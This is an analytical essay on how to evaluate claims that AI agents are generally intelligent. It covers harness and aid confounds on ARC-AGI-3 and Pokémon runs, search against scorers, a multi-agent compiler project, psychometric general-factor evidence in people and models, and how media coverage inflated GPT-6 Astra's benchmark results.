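Suppose, using invented numbers, that a generally intelligent system would fail a task 10% of the time with its memory intact and 60% of the time without it, and that a narrower system would fail 90% of the time with memory and 95% without it. A failure with memory intact would then divide the odds that a system is generally intelligent by 9, while a failure without memory would divide them by only about 1.6.

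Not every improvement from a better harness reveals a hidden ability. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on the public games by itself and 96.42 when it could read manuals that an agent running GPT-5.6 had written about them. The manuals explained how the games worked, and the games test whether a player can figure that out. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an even clearer case. In April, a harness into which ARC Prize had built as much human intelligence as possible scored 95.3% on the public games, a few weeks after the best model had scored 0.50% on the private games.

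An evaluator should check what an aid contains. The model's retained reasoning contains only what it worked out itself, while a manual written by someone else may contain the solution.

When a model uses tools, its contribution is harder to separate from the harness's. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers couldn't run code. That is right for a comparison with those testers, but the harness supplied only the means to run code, and a person who writes a program to solve a maze normally gets credit for the solution.

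### Pokémon with fewer aids

AI companies and hobbyists have used the early Pokémon games as informal tests of long-term goal pursuit since 2025. The games take a person about 25 hours to finish. The player explores a large map, trains a team of creatures and must defeat eight gym leaders, each of whom awards a badge, before the final battles.

Early harnesses handled much of the perception and navigation for the models. *Research Notes*, an account of running three models on *Pokémon Red*, calls their vision of the game really bad. It considers adding a second copy of Claude just to give directions from a map, which it describes as "a lot of spoon-feeding". In Anthropic's public stream, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a navigation tool and a text description of the game's state taken from the emulator's memory, but it still needed about 35,000 actions to get near the third gym.

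Step counts from different harnesses are hard to compare because a step can be one button press in one harness and a walk across the whole screen in another. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports 6,470 steps for GPT-5 and 18,184 for o3, but these numbers can't be compared with Claude's 35,000.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the first game in the series, using only screenshots. It had no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game's state. Earlier Claude models had struggled even with such aids. If the announcement is accurate, it nearly rules out the harness as an explanation for the model's success.

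Anthropic published neither the harness nor the number of attempts, so a hobbyist, Hu, tried to repeat the result. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5* describes a harness of about 800 lines that gives the model one screenshot per turn and its own notes. The model can only press buttons and rewrite the notes, and it has to summarise its history every 20 turns. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, which cost $65.40. This gives Anthropic's claim some support, but it is a single run and covers only the opening section.

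Hu then read the model's reasoning and found that its notes at turn 78 already included a plan to collect "Oak's Parcel", an item the game didn't mention until turn 219. Hu had instructed the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but the plan evidently drew on knowledge of the plot. Removing the maps had taken away only the game knowledge that the harness supplied, not the model's own.

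In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu tested what the model could do without that knowledge by using the same harness on a fan-made game from January 2026 in which the player joins the villains. The game had hardly any guides. Each run lasted 2,000 decisions.

| | *FireRed* | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" in the model's own text | 264 | 905 |
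| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |

The model took notes about as often in both games but got about a third as far in the unfamiliar one. It walked past a building it needed and couldn't find the building again when a quest sent it there five hours later. It also learned some things from scratch, such as which kinds of water it could cross, and it planned and won a rematch against a character who had beaten it.

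Hu points out that the fan-made game also has a harder map, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap. Each game was run only once, so luck could explain some of it too. A better test would be *FireRed* with its geography secretly rearranged, which Hu plans to try.

Experiments on aids are easily confounded. In a later run, described in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, Hu deleted the instructions about keeping notes and about how many buttons to press at once, and the model played faster than it had in *FireRed*. Perhaps it never needed the instructions, but the game was also different, so we can't tell whether they had helped.

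### How search can finish a long task

An agent can also complete a long task by making many attempts that each take little compute, if a scorer reliably identifies the good ones. Scoring after every stage helps far more than scoring only at the end.

Suppose a task has 20 stages and the agent gets each one right in 10% of attempts. If it finds out only at the end whether it succeeded, each full run has a chance of

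0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

and it will never finish. If a scorer checks each stage and the agent can retry until it passes, it needs about 10 attempts per stage, or 200 in total. An observer who sees only the finished product would think that the agent had done twenty difficult things in a row.

This works only if the scorer is very good. Suppose it passes every correct attempt but also lets through 1% of the wrong ones. The chance that an attempt it accepts is really correct is then

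0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 92%

and the chance that all 20 accepted stages are correct is only 18%. If the scorer lets through just 0.1% of the wrong attempts, that chance rises to 84%. The agent is equally capable in both cases. The agent also needs to be able to undo its mistakes, which is easy with code but not with an email to a customer.

Researchers have long used search on Chollet's puzzles, where each puzzle's worked examples can be used to score candidate solutions. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. ARC Prize lists his score as 43% on the first version of the benchmark, at a cost of $40,000. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) says the defining theme of the 2025 competition was the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for a single task.

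"Brute" is too strong a word for most of this search. Choosing the best of 8,192 programs supplies at most 13 bits of information, because 2¹³ = 8,192. Even a short program may take 200 bits to write down, so finding it by trying programs at random would take up to 2²⁰⁰ attempts. If one in every few thousand of a model's programs is right, the model has supplied most of the solution. This calculation doesn't show how much of the model's contribution comes from intelligence and how much from training on a lot of code.

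ARC Prize reports that brute-force methods still use many more actions than people do on ARC-AGI-3. A model can avoid these extra actions by searching inside its own simulation of the game, but it has to build an accurate one first.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

The best-documented example of all these explanations at once is a project from February 2026. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how he set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, without internet access, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game *Doom*, and it passes 99% of most test suites.

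The 16 agents did the two weeks of work in short sessions, each of which began without any memory of the ones before. Even if all 16 agents ran around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours. A simple loop started a new session whenever one ended. The agents kept track of the project through its files and claimed a task by writing its name to a shared folder so that two of them wouldn't do the same work.

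Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent most of his effort on the agents' environment, including the tests. He found good test suites, wrote more checks when he saw the agents making mistakes, and kept the test output short so that it wouldn't clutter their memory. Because Claude can't track time and would spend hours running tests, he gave it an option to run a small sample. He assigned some agents to specific jobs, such as removing duplicate code. When new features kept breaking old ones, he set up automatic checks that prevented this. He also specified part of the compiler's internal design.

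Carlini's most important contribution came when the agents got stuck on Linux. Until then, each could work on a different failing test. But Linux was one giant task, so all 16 agents kept running into the same bug, fixing it and overwriting each other's changes. Carlini's new test compiled most of Linux with GCC, a C compiler that people have developed for decades, and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the result failed, the fault was probably in the selected files, and repeating the test with fewer of them narrowed it down. This let each agent look for a different bug.

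The finished compiler still depends on GCC in places. Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start on ordinary PC processors. Claude's version was more than 60 kilobytes, over the limit of 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that part, which Carlini describes as cheating. Its own assembler and linker, which do the last steps of the translation, are buggy, and the demonstration video used GCC's. The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even when GCC has all optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems and mostly failed.

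| Explanation | What it covers | What it leaves over |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | The general design, which textbooks and public compilers describe in detail | Getting 100,000 new lines to work together |
| Harness and human design | Keeping going for two weeks, sharing out the work, getting past the impasse on Linux | Writing the code and diagnosing most of the bugs |
| Search against a scorer | Removing errors until nearly all the tests passed | Proposing fixes good enough to find within the budget |
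| The reference compiler | Locating faults in the Linux build, and the 16-bit code | The 99% pass rate, which came before Carlini used GCC this way |

Familiarity with existing compilers probably explains much of Claude's success in writing one. The developer Simon Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and found Claude's compiler more like a competent textbook implementation than an experimental research compiler. An agent without internet access can't look up GCC's code, but it may have read it in training.

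The compiler's defects are also consistent with search against a scorer. It does best at what the tests measured, whether programs run correctly, and worse at speed and code quality. Neglect can't fully explain this, though, because Carlini had assigned one agent to make the compiled programs more efficient.

The agents' work is still impressive. They wrote a large, working program, and no amount of testing would have helped if they had proposed random changes. The model mattered too. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models, and Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. The project is strong evidence that Opus 4.6 could program well where good tests existed, but fairly weak evidence about how it would do without them. For example, a bicycle-rental firm that replaces its booking system can test the new system against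 the old one only for the features it keeps.

### Finding out which explanation is right

Evaluators can separate these explanations by comparing runs with different harnesses, aids and scorers. As with any run, they should fix the conditions in advance so that nobody can choose the most flattering ones afterwards.

Evaluators can separate a model's contribution from its harness's by running two models in each of two harnesses. If one model succeeds in 80% and 75% of runs and the other in 30% and 25%, the model accounts for most of the difference. If both succeed in about 80% of runs with one harness and 30% with the other, the harness does. If only one combination works, the success should be credited to that combination. Karten's *Continual Harness* follows part of this design by running two harnesses with the same model and matching interfaces on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Each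 game ran only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

The next step is to remove the aids one at a time, starting with any that contain knowledge of the task, such as maps, manuals or a list of stages, and then to remove them together. Zheng and colleagues' results show why both tests are necessary. Removing either the subtasks or the final check from their full harness lowered the score by only 1.7 points out of 100, but removing both lowered it by 5, because each had partly made up for the other's absence.

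The evaluator should set the same limits on tokens, attempts and actions for every version being compared. Zheng and colleagues' full harness took 54 minutes per task on average, compared with 28 for the simplest version. Some of the full harness's advantage may have come from the extra computing, and the simplest version might have caught up if it had spent the same time on a second attempt.

Finally, an evaluator could weaken the scorer by replacing detailed error messages with a pass or fail, limiting how often the agent can run the tests, and keeping some tests back until the end. For the compiler, this would mean taking away GCC, allowing each agent a few test runs a day, and judging the result on programs that the agents had never compiled. If the agents succeed almost as often, search against the scorer doesn't explain their success. A large drop is harder to interpret because human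 programmers depend on tests too. The evaluator should therefore also give a few compiler engineers the same restrictions and see how much worse they do.

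## Testing whether success carries over to other abilities

Suppose Carlini's 16 agents had written their compiler with a bare harness, a handful of test runs and no help from GCC. That would rule out most of the rival explanations, but the agents might still be good only at software. Inferring general intelligence from such a project means assuming that an agent that can manage a long job in one field would also do well in others. This assumption is natural because something like it holds for people.

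### What goes together in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, writes that it has held up across many populations and sets of tests. Researchers commonly measure it with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. In people this sum, the first component, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in scores. Spearman called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence.

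The statistic doesn't show that *g* is a single ability. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, argued that each test draws on many small processes, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. On that view, *g* summarises a person's abilities but doesn't cause them.

Mental tests and long projects may both require goal management, which means keeping several goals in mind and acting on each at the right time. The best-known evidence comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which each problem is a grid of figures with one missing. The test-taker works out the rules behind the rows and columns and picks the figure that fits. Carpenter, Just and Shell (*What One Intelligence Test Measures*, 1990) recorded students' eye movements and spoken reasoning as they solved these problems, then wrote two programs that imitated the students. One program performed like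 the median student. The other performed like the best students because it could find more abstract rules and had a component that tracked its goals, so it could finish one part of a problem and return to the rest.

Carpenter, Just and Shell also taught students a way of solving the Tower of Hanoi that requires remembering a stack of subgoals. Students who made more errors on Raven's also made more errors on the tower, with a correlation of about 0.77.

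If hard items are hard because they require more goals, as this account claims, scores on them should correlate more strongly with working memory than scores on easy items do. Unsworth and Engle (2005) review studies suggesting that difficulty makes little difference to this correlation, so something other than the number of goals may explain most of it.

In a 1996 study by the neuroscientist John Duncan and his colleagues, letters and digits flashed up in pairs, and participants read aloud the letters on one side. Late in each sequence, a plus sign meant they should read from the right, and a minus sign meant the left. Some people ignored the sign even though they could state the rule afterwards. Duncan called this goal neglect. He found it in patients with damage to the frontal lobes and, among healthy people, mostly in those with low scores on tests similar to Raven's. In later experiments,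 neglect depended more on how many rules the instructions contained than on how much people had to do at any one moment.

Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's shop, did something similar when it announced the end of discount codes and then offered them again within days. The two cases may not have the same cause.

People who score well on cognitive tests can still manage goals poorly. In 1991, Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess reported on three patients whose head injuries had damaged the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, but they had severe difficulty with simple errands in a shopping street, such as buying a loaf of bread, under rules such as entering a shop only to buy something. In another test, they had 15 minutes to divide among several easy tasks and typically spent too long on one. Shallice and Burgess concluded that the patients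 couldn't bring an intention back to mind after a delay unless something in front of them prompted it.

These patients are a good reason to give AI systems long tasks as well as exams, since an exam could miss the same deficit. But they don't support inferring general intelligence from success at long tasks. They show that a person can do well on intelligence tests and still fail at errands, which doesn't imply that anyone who succeeds at errands must be intelligent in other respects.

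### Why machines may differ

A correlation between two abilities depends on the sample and on how its members acquired those abilities. Suppose a company trains its models separately on programming and contract law, increases both budgets with each new model, and gets scores of 30, 45 and 60 in each subject from three successive models. The two scores correlate perfectly across models, and the first principal component explains 100% of the variance. But learning to program contributed nothing to the models' knowledge of law. If the company stopped paying for legal training, the next model might score 75 in programming but still 60 in law.

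Krakauer gives several reasons to expect something like this in real data. Models aren't independent draws from a natural population, because developers design each one to improve on the last, so later models are better than early ones at everything. In the same way, shoe size predicts vocabulary in a sample that mixes toddlers and adults. Models also learn from overlapping collections of web text, and companies optimise for benchmarks they know about.

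Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in its own data. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, and it isn't much lower for benchmarks of different kinds than for those of the same kind. But some benchmarks cover models released years apart. METR's time horizons, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and practically any test would rank those two models in the same order.

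*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with people, giving 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tests. The first component accounted for 39% of the variance in the models' scores, close to the usual range for people, but it correlated at about 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. When the effect of size was removed from every test, the first component still accounted for 27% of the variance, compared with about 16% expected by chance for 54 models if the tests were unrelated. Size therefore explains only part of the common factor.

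The abilities also group differently in models than in people. Psychologists group the 13 tests by the ability they measure, such as working memory or cognitive control. Hou and colleagues asked whether a model's scores on tests in one group help to predict its other scores in that group, once the first component is known. The psychologists' grouping gave no reliable advantage, since about 15% of all possible groupings with the same group sizes did at least as well.

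One of the tests, the Stroop task, requires holding on to a rule, as Duncan's does. In the text version, the model has to name a colour label and ignore a conflicting word. Models gave the conflicting word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The gap was much smaller among the nine largest models, and none of the models was a leading commercial system, so the result shows little about Astra or Fable. But it does show that we can't assume a pattern of abilities found in people holds for machines.

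### The common factor in AI scores

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. Programming tests, mathematics contests, science questions and games have similar weights.

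The second component is more relevant to multi-step goals. It gives large positive weights to agentic tests, such as office work in a simulated company, operating a computer, and building factories in the game *Factorio*, and negative weights to video understanding, a visual physics test and the hardest mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, which is why it is called "Claudiness". GPT-5 was among the five lowest.

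This second component is weak evidence that skill at long tasks can partly separate from other abilities. If general capability alone determined scores on agentic tests, the component wouldn't exist. But it was only just larger than random data would produce, and Epoch AI filled in missing scores from those of similar models. The models Epoch AI names are also old.

Analyses published in 2026 don't settle how many factors underlie models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer reports that, on four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He takes this as a sign of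 growing specialisation, but cautions that the samples are small.

The samples are too small to support the trend, with only four models in the later period. Even if four models had completely random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still account for roughly 60% of the variance, because four points can differ in at most three independent directions and one of these usually dominates by chance. A figure of 64% from such a small sample is therefore little evidence for or against the trend.

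We can't tell what the dominant factor is from its size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it often stands in for the size of the language models, which has no counterpart in human populations. When he built a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, the dominant factor disappeared. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which also applies factor analysis to language models, describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical, not cognitive.

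Epoch AI distinguishes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

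An agent's scores may rise across many fields because it has a general ability or because developers paid to train it on each one. The difference matters a great deal for a claim about general intelligence. If the gains depend on training in each field, success at long software projects is little evidence of how the agent would do in a field that nobody has paid to train it on. An investor may not care about the difference, since scores rise in both cases.

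### Measuring the generality of one system

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure in 2021 that needs results from only one system, which avoids the problem of choosing a population. They separate *capability*, which is roughly how much a system can do, from *generality*, which is how evenly its successes cover the tasks up to some level of difficulty.

Two systems could each attempt 100 tasks, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty, and both solve 50. One might solve every task up to level 5 and none above it, while the other solves half the tasks at every level.

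| | Uniform system | Scattered system |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at levels 1 to 5 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Solved at levels 6 to 10 | 0 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Spread of successes | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Generality (1 ÷ spread) | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The spread comes from Dhar and colleagues' formula, with a sum over the ten levels in place of the integral. For the uniform system, the average difficulty of a success is 3, and the squared distances from it add up to 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, so the spread is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. The same calculation gives 6.4 for the scattered system, so the uniform system is twice as general. The formula unfairly penalises systems that solve harder tasks, but this matters less when the systems being compared have equal average scores.

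The scattered system might solve every software task and no legal task. A demonstration on a level 10 software task would make it look far superior to the uniform system, which can't get past level 5. But a client with a simple job that involves both software and a contract should choose the uniform system.

Whether a system's performance looks even across tasks depends on how difficulty is measured. Suppose a system easily solves proofs that people find hard but struggles with visual puzzles that people find simple. Its performance will look uneven if difficulty is based on how long people take, but may look uniform if difficulty is based on how often AI systems fail, because other systems probably struggle with the same puzzles. A claim of human-like generality therefore requires a difficulty scale based on human performance.

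*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a model in each domain by how many human standard deviations it is above or below the human average. It defines jaggedness as the standard deviation of those scores across domains. In the paper's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 above the average in a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on ARC's visual puzzles, which gives a jaggedness of 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro is 2.29 above the average in the contest and 0.47 above it on the puzzles. Its jaggedness is lower, at 0.91, mostly because it improved on the puzzles.

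Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics baseline as expert but the puzzle baseline as the general population. Comparing the models with ordinary adults in both domains would make them look more jagged. The index is also useful only alongside the average, because a system that is equally bad at everything has a jaggedness of zero.

### How uneven current systems are

Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, pooled results from 745 agents on 30 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by type of work. They then averaged the highest success rate any agent achieved on each task.

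| Kind of work | Best results, averaged |
|---|---|
| Choosing and calling software functions | 0.97 |
| Programming | 0.80 |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 0.71 |
| Research and reasoning | 0.68 |
| Office and professional work | 0.57 |

This profile combines the performance of different agents, chosen for each task after the results were known, so no single agent has it. Even with this selection, they did much worse at professional work than at programming.

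Some of that gap comes from the scoring. One of the seven benchmarks of professional work, a set of 1,000 legal tasks, requires an agent to pass every check on a task. Agents passed about 29% of the individual checks but passed every check in only 0.17% of runs. Only five agents took this test, so even taking the best result on each task, the average can't exceed about 1%. Without this benchmark, the figure for professional work would be about 0.66, nearly the same as for research. Differences between domains may therefore reflect how strictly evaluators score the work in each one, which is a good reason to use the same scoring rule throughout.

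A better comparison is between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. If the ability to learn unfamiliar games were a large part of general intelligence, we would expect some improvement elsewhere. But according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra launched with the same score as Sol, 61, on the overall index of Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm.

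Astra also ranked lower than Sol had on the firm's version of GDPval, which tests workplace tasks from 44 occupations. It did worse in customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. But Artificial Analysis found that Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from Sol's 92%, and that Astra used about a third as many tokens on software benchmarks.

An average can stay the same because gains on some tests cancel out losses on others, and a model can lose rank because its competitors improved. Astra could therefore still have learned something of general use, but the results count against the idea that the ability behind its jump on ARC-AGI-3 also determines how well it does professional work. OpenAI's figures are uneven too, with 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 41.4% on a test of multistep business workflows, though percentages on different tests aren't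 directly comparable.

Ethan Mollick's account of Claude Fable 5.2 suggests what such unevenness looks like to a user. He defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges that Fable is "almost" there. Besides the business plan, he gave it tasks in several fields. It turned a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console on the first attempt, though he knew of no public instructions for this. It also wrote six games for the console.

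Most of the shortcomings Mollick found in Fable were in taste and judgment. He asked it to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next resembled a children's game. Fable also confidently explained why a poem's rhythm mattered without considering what Auden had said about it. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but noticed none of them itself. Its research paper ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

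That last failure looks like poor goal management. Fable pursued the small goal of answering each criticism at the expense of the main goal of writing a publishable paper. Shallice and Burgess's patients also spent too long on individual tasks, though Fable's behaviour may have a quite different cause. Mollick chose the jobs and judged the results himself, and he isn't sure whether some of the faults came from Fable or from his instructions. But a test that checked only for errors would have missed most of these faults.

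### A transfer test

To test whether success at long tasks carries over, an evaluator should take an agent that reliably finishes long jobs in one field and try it in others. The evaluator must choose the other fields before anyone has seen how the agent does in them. The safest method is to draw them at random from an existing list, such as the official classification of occupations that Krsteski and colleagues use to label their tasks. The evaluator can exclude jobs that need a body, but only before the draw.

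Each job should take a skilled person about as long as the jobs the agent already does, because otherwise the agent might fail because of the job's length. Nobody may train the model further or adjust its instructions for a particular field. The agent may read the manuals a new employee would get and learn from them during the run. Few people could do accounting on their first day without such help, so withholding it would hold the agent to a higher standard than people.

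The harness must also stay the same across fields. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) reports that a model and its harness contribute separately to an agent's performance on coding benchmarks. If an engineer built a special harness for each field, good results might show only that the engineer understood the fields. A fair test would give the agent the same tools in every field, including those that a particular task doesn't need.

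The number of fields determines how much a perfect result would prove. If an agent could handle 70% of the fields on the list, the chance of drawing ten that it can handle would be

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

so success in all ten would be good evidence that it can handle more than 70%. To show in the same way that it can handle more than 90%, the evaluator would need about 29 fields, because 0.9²⁹ ≈ 5%. Repeated runs in one field don't add to this count. The report should give each field's result separately, since an average can hide complete failure in some of them.

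Even a perfect result wouldn't show that one ability explains it, because the developer may have trained the model in all of those fields. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores follow the general component, but points out that outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model without knowing what was in its training data.

Researchers can avoid this problem by training two copies of an open-weight model, one on long software projects and the other on the same amount of short programming exercises, and then testing both on long jobs in other fields. Suppose the original model finishes 40% of long accounting jobs, the copy trained on short exercises finishes 42%, and the copy trained on long projects finishes 55%. Practice at programming would then account for about 2 points of the improvement, and practice at long projects for the other 13. If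 both copies finished 42%, training on long projects would have added nothing useful for accounting beyond what the short exercises did, even if it had improved the model's programming.

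## How observers turn results into claims

Few people with an opinion about an agent have read its transcripts. Most have seen a score, a headline or a remark by someone they trust, each of which leaves something out. Even careful evaluators can't control how other people describe their results. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is a good example because most of the steps from test to headline happened on one day.

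### From 62.7% to "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. The same day, ARC Prize published two top scores for it, 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize called the results "meaningful progress towards generalization" and added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

OpenAI's launch post used the 99.9% figure for Astra. Its results table listed that figure alongside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Astra had run with two settings changed. The size of Astra's lead over Sol depends heavily on which figures we compare.

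| Comparison | Astra | Sol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As widely reported, on different harnesses | 99.9% | 7.8% | 12.8 |
| Both on the Standard harness | 62.7% | 7.8% | 8.0 |
| Both with their reasoning preserved | 99.9% | 38.3% | 2.6 |

The comparison in the last row is also imperfect, because Sol's 38.3% comes from OpenAI's own July test on the public games. Those are easier than the private games, so the ratio on the private games would probably be higher.

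At a press briefing that day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model," and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026).

News coverage soon dropped Brockman's hedges. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributed the view to OpenAI, writing that the company "says" Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. That evening, Constantin (2026) stated it flatly in the headline *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, which fairly summarizes what Brockman believes but overstates how sure he sounded. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim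 of AGI in its launch materials.

Some journalists handled the score well. Business Standard gave both figures and wrote that the 99.9% needs a caveat every time someone quotes it. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* announced in its headline that Astra had surpassed people at tackling the unknown, but it also gave the 62.7% and said that nobody could yet call this AGI. TNW later admitted that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses.

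Some corrections went too far. TNW claimed in its headline that OpenAI's number "came from a harness, not the model", but Sol scored only 38.3% with similar help, so the model mattered a great deal. Live Science described the Provider Adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW says it uses documented features any developer can call.

There was also a dispute about figures that changed after publication. TNW relays a finding by *Fortune* that OpenAI had altered five results in its launch post. For example, Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. TNW writes that the pattern "runs mostly one way", in Astra's favour, but only two of the five edits it describes made Astra look better by comparison. The other three raised the scores of Sol or of Anthropic's models.

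Another change was to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which was 98.6% in a draft OpenAI sent to journalists and 99.9% in the published post. Both figures appear in ARC Prize's table, the first at maximum reasoning effort and the second at high effort. The reason for the change was probably fairly innocent, since OpenAI says in its notes that it reports the best score at any effort level. But this still creates a small selection effect, which readers can't allow for if they see only the final figure.

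### What people infer from one success

Like journalists, anyone who watches a system do one thing forms some view of what else it can do, and researchers have measured how people make these extrapolations.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people recruited online to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law to elementary mathematics. The survey produced 18,972 pairs of estimates.

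For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. This was reasonable, because a good answer about Japanese literature is little evidence of knowledge of physics. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, then surveyed more pairs of that kind. The model's predictions were fairly accurate, which means that people generalise in consistent ways.

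The trouble starts when people use these inferences to decide what work to give a model. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x)), summed over all questions x

where h(x | f) is the share of the work that question x makes up once people have formed a view of model f, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary benchmark fixes the shares in advance. Here they depend on what people believe about the model, so a better model can do worse.

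In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People who see the first model's limits give it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. People who see the second model solve a multivariable problem assume it can also solve easier, single-variable ones. If they give it equal amounts of all three kinds of problem, it gets a third of them wrong, even though it can do everything the first model can and more.

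Vafa and colleagues then combined real models' answers with their statistical model of people's beliefs. Larger models did better when mistakes did little harm. But when mistakes were harmful enough that people would use a model only where they felt sure of it, the largest models could do worse, because a few good answers had made people too confident. Nobody deployed the models based on these beliefs, and the models are from 2024 or earlier, so I would not expect the exact pattern to hold for Astra.

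Their arithmetic example relies on an assumption that works well with people, which is that someone who can do a hard task can usually do easier ones. Here "hard" means hard for a person. The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux have studied how people project this human scale of difficulty onto AI. The same assumption affects how we interpret product launches, such as OpenAI's demonstrations of Astra laying out a circuit board, building a 3D city and drafting a tax return. A person who could do all three would be extremely versatile, so viewers naturally assume that Astra can also do the hundreds of tasks between them, but with a model each of those tasks needs its own evidence.

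### Misjudging one's own gain

Even experts who use a system every day can misjudge what it does for them. In METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%.

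A job that took an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, while the programmer's own estimate would have been 48. Even though the programmers had done the work themselves, they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

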